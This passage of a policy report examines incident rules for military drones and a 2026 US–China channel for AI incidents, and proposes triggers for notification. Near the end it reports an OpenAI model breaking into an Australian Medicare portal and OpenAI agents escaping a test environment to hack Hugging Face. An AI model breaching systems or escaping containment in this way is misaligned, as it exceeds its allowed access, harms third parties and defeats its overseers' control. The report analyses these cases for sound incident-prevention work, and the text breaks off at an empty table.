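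Drafters also lack agreed terms. Watkin notes in *Drone Warfare* (2025) that writers use "unmanned aircraft", "unmanned aerial vehicle" and several other terms. A definition based on autonomy would be even harder to apply. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Shugart argues that autonomy is mostly software, so a craft that chooses its own targets can look the same as one that a pilot controls remotely. It would be simpler to apply the rules to any military craft with nobody on board, however it makes its decisions.

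### The underwater glider, December 2016

On 15 December 2016 the US survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover two underwater gliders some 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* reports that a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. The gliders were part of a fleet of about 130 that the US Navy used to collect unclassified data such as water temperature, according to Lawfare's *Water Wars*.

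The glider couldn't answer a radio call, but the crew of the *Bowditch* could answer for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Relations already tense, China warship seizes US Navy underwater drone* (2016) reported that the Chinese crew acknowledged the American messages but did not respond to the demand to return the glider. The United States then made a formal diplomatic protest. An American official told the Reuters reporter Stewart that the glider was marked in English as US property.

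The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other state may seize it. China's defence ministry said that Chinese sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to keep passing ships safe. It promised to return the device, but objected to American surveys near China and complained that Washington had publicised the matter. On 19 December a Chinese warship handed the glider to the destroyer USS *Mustin* near where the Chinese crew had taken it, according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

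The two accounts differ on what the object was. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. China should therefore have left the glider alone if it was a military vessel, but picking it up was ordinary seamanship if it was unidentified debris. China's account is hard to believe, since the *Bowditch* was close by and its crew was asking for the glider back.

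Geography doesn't explain the seizure either. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China’s Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, regards it as a purely political act, not an attempt to enforce China's view of the law in a zone it claims. A better definition would probably not have prevented such an act, but it would have removed the excuse. A clause could cover any equipment a ship has put in the water and require the finder to return it once the owner identifies it by radio.

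### The Black Sea collision, March 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, about 75 miles southwest of Crimea. The encounter lasted 30 to 40 minutes. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller. The drone's operators then brought it down in the sea. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*, cites an American count of 19 close passes.

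Russia denied any contact. Its defence ministry said the drone had manoeuvred sharply, lost control and hit the water, according to TASS's *US drone violates boundaries of airspace regime established for special operation* (2023). The ministry also said the drone was flying with its transponders off, inside a temporary zone that Russia had declared for its war in Ukraine and announced to all airspace users. Washington maintained that the drone was in international airspace, where it needed no Russian permission.

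Russia's argument about the zone had some merit. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* tests it against American military doctrine, which lets a state at war control the "immediate area or vicinity" of its naval operations. If Russian warships were operating nearby and the drone was endangering them, the interception was arguably lawful under that doctrine. Farther from such operations, Russia could only warn aircraft of danger. Just Security's analyst thinks the second case is more likely and concludes that the fighters almost certainly broke the duty to fly with due regard for other aircraft. But the facts that would settle the question, such as what the drone was collecting and for whom, are probably classified.

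The State Department summoned Russia's ambassador. The next day Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, for the first time since October, and the two countries' top generals also talked. Russian officials had refused American military calls in the first months of the war, according to Baldor and Copp's *Defense Secretary Austin, Gen. Milley say U.S. has resumed contact with Russia* (2023), so the call itself was some progress. The two sides' accounts of the incident still differed. Shoigu said that the United States had provoked it by ignoring Russia's flight restrictions, RFE/RL reported, and Austin said that American flights would continue wherever the law allowed. Both the flights and the interceptions continued. In August a Russian fighter met another MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and the drone turned away, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s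 Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023).

Unlike the Hainan collision of 2001, this one left no crew for the two governments to argue over. Washington also had video from the drone's camera to publish.

Shugart writes that the fighters' conduct would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had been crewed. He doubts that a rule covering drones would have stopped them, because a state can break a rule when it wants to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said the interception and aggressive flying were intentional but that it was unclear whether the collision was.

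### Whether losing a machine is an incident

Governments have reacted less strongly to the loss of a drone than they might to the death of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Shugart sees a possible benefit, since states can show resolve by destroying a machine and then step back. The same reasoning also makes states more tempted to shoot down drones, and to send their own where they would not risk a crew.

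After an American F-16 shot down an armed Turkish drone over Syria in 2023, the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* examined whether the shootdown was a use of force, which would require a legal justification even between allies. An incident agreement can require a call whenever one side seizes, disables or downs the other's drone, without settling whether the act was a use of force.

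Encounter rules should also cover the recovery of wreckage. The MQ-9 that crashed in the Black Sea cost $32 million and contained sensitive technology. The United States had no ship there to recover it because the sea had been closed since early 2022 to warships based elsewhere. American officials told Baldor and Copp that Russian ships had gone to the site and tried to collect the pieces.

### Telling a malfunction from an order

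Suppose state B sends an uncrewed patrol boat within 8 miles of the islet that state A holds. A's frigate calls the boat by radio and gets no reply. The boat may have no equipment for the usual frequency, its link to its operator may have failed, or the operator may have chosen not to reply. The frigate's captain has to decide what to do without knowing which explanation is true.

Drone flights into the Baltic states in 2026 show how hard it can be, even for investigators, to determine why a drone crossed a border. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* describes three Ukrainian drones that crossed from Russia into Latvia on 7 May. One exploded at an oil storage site 40 kilometres from the border. Latvia protested to Russia, and three days later Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones with electronic warfare.

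The article also suggests that Russia may have sent false satellite signals, which can steer a drone to a chosen place. Or Russia may only have jammed the real signals, and a drone's onboard AI may then have mistaken a Latvian oil terminal for a Russian one. In that case, neither Russia nor Ukraine would have intended the strike. The legal result depends partly on which rule applies. The article argues that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty even if it meant no harm, whereas force used "against" a state implies some purpose.

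A duty to call should therefore depend on the event, such as a drone crossing a border or ceasing to respond. If it applied only to malfunctions, officials would have to find the cause before they could call. In September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, Belarus said it had warned Polish officers of drones that jamming had sent off course. Poland's top general confirmed that the warning arrived, although relations between the two countries were very poor.

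Operators may also be unable to recall a drone that has lost its link. The Indian–Pakistani ceasefire of May 2025 began 85 minutes after the call that arranged it, so a drone that was out of contact for two hours could have broken it even if nobody in either capital wanted that.

### Horowitz and Scharre's proposal

The most developed answer to these problems comes from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists on military technology. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), they propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and sea. Its main provisions would be:

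- written rules for how autonomous craft behave near another country's forces, which need not be legally binding
- information about planned deployments of such craft to disputed areas
- consultation between militaries, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

They also suggest that, alongside it, craft could use paint, lights or radio to show how autonomous they are, and states could close some areas to autonomous systems.

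They borrow INCSEA's combination of rules for crews and regular talks between officers. They also draw on prize law, the old European rules about which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Governments then could not reach their warships and privateers for long periods, so states needed rules that worked without new instructions. An autonomous drone is in a similar position.

Horowitz and Scharre write that, ideally, breaking the rules would harm the state that broke them. They give the example of refusing to take prisoners, which encourages the enemy to fight to the end. A state could likewise announce that its drones will fire only if someone fires at them. If every state did so, none would gain by firing first.

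Such rules are hard to verify because a state cannot tell how a rival's drone is programmed by observing it. Horowitz and Scharre reply that the rules would govern outward behaviour, which the other side can observe. That is true of only some of their provisions. Shugart's CNAS report lists a drone's position, movements, markings and broadcasts as verifiable. It lists a drone's autonomy, its response to attack and sometimes its ownership as unverifiable. On that view, a label showing the degree of autonomy would have little value, and a rival would have to take on trust a promise not to shoot first.

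Shugart proposes a signal to show that a drone has "gone rogue" and is out of its operator's control. A state could abuse it by sending a drone on a deliberate intrusion and then calling it a malfunction. In Fearon's terms, the signal would be cheap talk. It would be more believable if sending it disadvantaged the sender, for instance by giving the other side permission to disable the drone and requiring the owner to report its last known course and whether it was armed.

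Militaries also worry about revealing capabilities, because a rival that knows how a drone reacts to a close approach can exploit that reaction. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, since the rival can already provoke the drone and watch its response, which the report calls "stimulative intelligence". An agreement can limit disclosure to the distances and signals used in peacetime. Horowitz and Scharre similarly suggest that states could describe their testing procedures without giving technical details, though they admit that this might help a rival build more effective weapons.

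Some disclosures would be dangerous without a matching restriction. If both sides promised that their drones would turn back if they lost their link, A could clear the water around its islet by jamming every drone that came near. The promise would have to come with a ban on such jamming, which Shugart also recommends. Even then, each side might suspect the other of jamming whenever a drone turned around.

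Closing areas to autonomous craft raises the boundary dispute again. Horowitz and Scharre mention overlapping territorial claims and exclusive economic zones as candidates for closure, but concede that a government may think withdrawing would weaken its claim. Shugart does not expect a permanent agreement on which areas to restrict. He suggests that either military could announce during a crisis that drones in certain areas must be unarmed.

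Chinese views are mixed. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited INCSEA as an example. But Chinese experts tend to see verification as favoring the stronger side, according to Shugart's report. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) reports that retired Chinese officers also regarded the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid multilateral limits on autonomous weapons. American observers were equally suspicious of China, which had called for a ban only on weapons that both kill indiscriminately and cannot be recalled.

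The idea of encounter rules for military AI systems has received little work relative to its importance. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore it. After one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all previous days combined.

Horowitz (2026) renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He describes a forum for sharing information about military systems "with machine-learning attributes", which could build on US–China maritime talks. That wording suits a discussion between officials, but it would be a poor test of when encounter rules apply at sea, because a captain can't see whether a boat uses machine learning. Godek and Elmgren would also adapt existing channels, including the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link, for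 military AI "in the physical world". Shugart would start smaller, with a unilateral American promise to apply the 2014 and 2015 rules and CUES to drones, followed by small amendments negotiated with China. This is the most practical starting point because it needs no new institution. However, Shugart warns that such measures may do little in a full crisis, when both sides might want to use drones to take risks.

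### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made one joint commitment on military AI. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to define AI, because the commitment is to keep a human making the decision, whatever kind of machine might replace that person. The 2003 ceasefire in Kashmir similarly worked without a complete map.

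Horowitz and Scharre had suggested such a commitment three years earlier. They thought that cheating would do the other side little harm, since most states would sign only if they already made launch decisions that way. They also noted that a state might refuse if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike and wanted an automatic system to retaliate. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system of this kind.

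The affirmation includes no means of verification and sets up no communication channel. It does not rule out AI in early warning or in advice to leaders, where a false alarm could mislead the person who makes the decision. It also does not cover conventional weapons. CNAS noted in 2022 that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but that shipboard defence systems which might be involved in a naval confrontation did not.

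## The US–China channel for AI incidents and what each side says it covers

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*), six months before Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Fudan University traces the idea for the talks to the leaders' summit in San Francisco in November 2023. No second round followed under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

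The governments resumed these talks in 2026 and agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have published only brief statements about it, so most of what outsiders know comes from speeches and interviews, mainly those given by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

The new talks began amid US accusations of theft. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that groups mostly based in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American AI systems, which means training other models on their answers, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026).

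Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in Beijing the following month that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he spoke broadly of developing and governing AI for the common good. Bessent was more specific, saying he expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminal groups, according to DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*.

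In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks took place during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng co-chaired the talks, where they agreed on a channel for major AI incidents. The two presidents announced the channel at the end of that week.

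### The two September statements

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page statement on 26 September. The Associated Press called the statement "light on details" in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

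| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI-related incidents |
| What the talks are about | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |

The American column follows *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the US broadcaster VOA. The Chinese column follows the Associated Press and the wording Gilad Abiri repeated in the Chinese business outlet Caixin in November. Apart from the name, the two statements describe much the same arrangement.

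### Whether "SI" covers less than "AI"

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost every task. The channel would probably have nothing to cover yet under that definition.

The administration evidently means something broader by SI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, describes SI as the administration's preferred term for the technology, and VOA treats the two terms as synonyms. Trump has said that Xi likes the term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chinese accounts of later official remarks, including Xi's own in November, still use "artificial intelligence". Neither government has publicly suggested that the channel's scope depends on which term is used, so for now the difference appears to be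 only in name.

It could still cause trouble later, because nobody has defined the American term. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a definition. Consider three possible incidents:

- An AI agent from a leading laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into a foreign network.
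- A criminal gang uses a small, freely available model to write malware that shuts down a port.
- The image-recognition software on a naval patrol boat mistakes a fishing boat for a target.

The channel covers all three if SI means AI, but only the first if SI means only the most capable models. Under the narrower reading, a government could keep quiet about the other two without breaking its word. The MMCA's undefined phrase about international law left room for a similar argument after the Hainan collision. The two governments could prevent this one by adding a sentence to the channel's procedures stating that both names refer to the same technology.

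The word "serious" may matter more than "super". Bessent has described a channel for "serious incidents", whereas the Chinese wording in Caixin refers only to "AI-related incidents". Read literally, the Chinese wording would include a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, which is too minor for a call to Washington, so the channel needs a threshold. If the governments don't set one together, each will judge how serious its own incidents are and will have an interest in finding them minor.

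It is also unclear whose AI the channel covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes warnings about incidents involving a country's own models. If thieves in a third country stole an American model and used it against a Chinese bank, Washington might know about the theft and Beijing about the attack, but neither would know which of them should call.

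### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the arrangement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology. He described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that either side should be able to send a warning promptly.

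Comparing tests could prevent some incidents, whereas an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri calls the channel a good first step and argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan touches on that subject, but an exchange of practices doesn't require any company to act.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Trump told reporters he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". An NPR report carried by KJZZ noted that there were no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because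 he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Bessent announced a more specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone boat that fires on a trawler, but the other two might not, because one burst of gunfire is unlikely to count as a major action or operation.

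China's account is more cautious still. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Foreign Ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If the two sides mean the same thing, they have gone beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but so far the claim that they agreed on conventional operations comes from the American side.

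### The round due in November

On 21 November United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. This seems to be the only published date. The leaders' meeting at the Shenzhen summit evidently didn't count as that session, though some observers had expected the two to coincide. On 24 November Abiri still described the session as due that month.

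It is unclear whether the session took place. As of 3 December, neither government appears to have announced a meeting, a result or a postponement. In a speech that day, Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, listed AI safety among the areas where the two countries should coordinate more. United Daily News covered the speech at length without mentioning a November round.

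A week without reports is weak evidence that the meeting did not take place. The two countries held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry spoke about it on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An AI meeting on 27 November could have gone unreported for as long.

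The timing was awkward, though. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported on 26 November that Washington had announced a new tariff system, under which duties on Chinese goods could apparently rise to 40 percent if the two countries' trade truce lapses on 10 January. City News Service also reported that the administration warned American companies a few days later about the risks of doing business in China, and that Beijing called the warning a smear. Either government could have wanted to delay the session or keep it quiet, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

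### What the public statements leave open

Even if the delegations met, they had most of the practical questions still to settle:

- Neither government has defined the trigger. A "serious" incident could be one that kills people, costs a certain amount of money or breaches a government network.
- Neither has named the offices that will run the channel. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier can't staff a duty desk at night.
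- There is no public deadline for a reply. Bessent's description concerns how quickly a government can send a warning, and an unanswered warning would still fit it.
- The governments have not said whether the channel covers military systems. A report about a malfunctioning naval drone could go through this channel, the Defense Telephone Link or whatever the separate military memorandum creates.
- Companies have no announced duties under the arrangement. Most advanced models belong to private firms, so a government may not know about an incident unless the firm reports it.
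- Nobody has explained what follows an alert. The receiving government might have to confirm receipt, share what it knows or help contain the damage, or it might have no duties at all.

Some of these gaps are normal two months after a summit, and the governments may have settled more in private. The missing deadline and offices are the most worrying because both gaps have weakened earlier US–China channels.

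### What each government wants

American officials want to stop dangerous uses of AI without helping China catch up. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also wants to sell China only older chips and to stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

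Beijing's public statements put more weight on human control and on the United Nations. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new mechanism reflected Washington's narrower focus on safety and warnings more than China's broader approach. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo did not say whether China was changing its position, but replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also said China was willing to keep talking to Washington and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

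China's main complaint is about access to technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, which Chinese firms had been renting in data centres overseas. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The same day, when a journalist asked about an AI supply chain agreement that Washington had signed with nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive circles, according to China News Service. That month, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security or build technological barriers, the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported.

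Despite the rhetoric, these aims overlap. Bessent also wants human judgment in command. Beijing shares Washington's worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, a misunderstanding close to the one Bessent hopes to prevent.

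Chinese commentators nonetheless doubt American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), some argued in July that Washington sought the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten controls anyway. Washington did tighten them with the November chip rules. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage, which is a fair description of what Bessent himself has said.

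Bessent's two roles make it harder to keep the chip dispute out of the AI talks. Bessent leads the dialogue for Washington, and his department wrote the new chip rules with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. United Daily News adds that officials prepared the November round within the two countries' trade consultations. One advantage is that Bessent and He already deal with each other regularly, so they would know each other in an emergency. But China has cancelled military talks over political quarrels before, and it could just as easily suspend AI talks over a tariff.

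Each side also has reasons to withhold information. A Chinese report of an accident could reveal which chips a laboratory was using, and American officials could use that to enforce export controls. An American report could reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers might exploit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

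### Whether a thin agreement is worth having

The best argument for starting small is that a more ambitious agreement would probably have failed. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in July that the two governments exchange technical practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms-control treaty. They would limit the talks to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva meeting.

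A narrow scope also helped the MMCA last. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term aim is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

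His explanation fits the dispute over chips, since neither government will readily give up something that might decide the race. It applies less well to the incident channel, because naming a duty office or promising to confirm receipt within an hour would not weaken either side's position in that race. The politics that can explain the lack of a treaty don't really explain why there is no published contact point.

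The case that the agreement is mostly symbolic is strongest here. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and announced something about AI after each meeting: first a dialogue, then a channel, then guardrails. None of these announcements came with public procedures. A leader can gain credit from such promises without telling a rival anything embarrassing. The Associated Press quoted a more hopeful reading from Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. But that would require officials who can use the channel without waiting for a summit, and neither government has yet identified any.

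The agreement is still worth having because it gives officials on both sides permission to work out the details and does little harm if they fail. The trade truce expires in January. If it lapses and the AI talks continue, that would be an early sign that both governments value the channel apart from the trade bargain.

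## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials still have to decide when to use their AI incident channel, which offices will run it and what they will tell each other. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, and governments already have notification arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks. Naval agreements such as INCSEA are less useful here, because an AI incident may have no clear location. A program can run on rented computers in one country, under the control of a company in another, and do damage in a third.

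### The competing proposals

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a line for both civilian and military AI, based on the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow and the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI on their existing ones. He also suggested that they announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement requires for some missile launches. That comparison is weak because a rival can see a missile launch anyway, so announcing it reveals little. A training run is hard to observe from outside, and announcing one would tell a rival that a new model is on the way.

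Karson and Koh's July 2026 outline for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) leaves out such announcements. It describes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about incidents. The institute's September report, by Godek and Elmgren, makes incident notices part of a standing dialogue that would also develop shared definitions and review incidents.

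The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wanted an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This was one of five results it hoped for from the September talks. Its wider aim was to start discussions about how to slow the development of the most advanced models. Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, saying that China would not join one. A channel that depended on agreement about slowing down would probably have taken a long time to set up.

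*Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Like the IAPS proposals, it stresses regular contact.

| Proposal | What the channel covers | Who runs it | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | Civilian and military AI | A new line or the existing hotlines | Notice of major training runs and new military systems |
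| Karson and Koh | Malfunction, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state actors | Civilian agencies | Regular non-emergency use |
| Godek and Elmgren | AI risks and incidents, with defence channels for military AI in the physical world | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | Shared definitions and joint reviews |
| Center for American Progress | Urgent safety concerns | No host named | Talks on slowing frontier AI; open publication of safety research |

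### The trigger

If the trigger is too low, duty officers will spend their time on minor reports. According to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, or about ten a day.

The specialists VOA interviewed would set the threshold at different levels. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems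 should reach both leaders quickly.

The two governments could use all of these thresholds by sending reports of different incidents to different people. Technical staff could exchange details of an unauthorised login, a duty office could handle the hospital incident, and only the most serious incidents would go to the presidents.

Numerical thresholds are hard to apply on the first day of an incident, though they look more objective. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would require notice of death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Nobody knows the losses while an attack is under way. The financial threshold is also low enough to include ordinary fraud. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention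 a single scam that used AI to take $25.6 million.

Public health offers a better method. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) also prefers the comparison with public health to one with arms control. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government that learns of an outbreak assesses whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making its assessment. Governments must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, regardless of these criteria.

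A government can answer these questions before it knows the cause of an outbreak or how many people are ill. A version for AI could ask:

1. Has the event caused serious harm, or could it soon do so?
2. Did an AI system do something its operator did not intend, or is the cause unexplained?
3. Has the event reached people or computer systems in the other country, or is it likely to?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

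Two yes answers would call for a notice. The fourth question replaces the one about travel and trade because a US–China channel is mainly meant to prevent a misunderstanding.

Location matters only in the third question, which concerns where the effects occur. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, has useful wording for the source. It covers the activities of a state and of any person or company "under its jurisdiction or control". The United States could similarly take responsibility for reporting what an American company's model did, even if the model was running on servers in Singapore. The convention is less helpful when nobody knows who built or controls the system. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the September proposal also seems to have included warnings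 about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. Either government should therefore be able to report an incident even if neither has jurisdiction or control over the system.

Each government would still answer the questions about its own incidents. Huxiu identifies this as the main unsettled issue, asking who decides whether a threat is serious and whether one side can set the threshold alone. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Publishing the same four questions in both languages would partly address that objection.

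As a further safeguard, WHO can act on news reports or other unofficial information and ask a government to confirm them. Two rivals would have no such intermediary, so in a bilateral channel each government would need the right to ask the other for confirmation.

### Two cases from 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, show how the four questions would work. In the first, OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines, and the model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental, was not intended for release and ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products.

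The break-in took place on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

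The other case is the attack on Hugging Face, a US-based platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped from the test environment. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI identified its own agents on about 20 July and said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the reporters that their account contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

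Both companies are American, so on the known facts no foreign government needed a warning. We can test the trigger by supposing the platform had been Chinese.

| Question | Medicare portal | Hugging Face, if it were Chinese |
|---|---|---|
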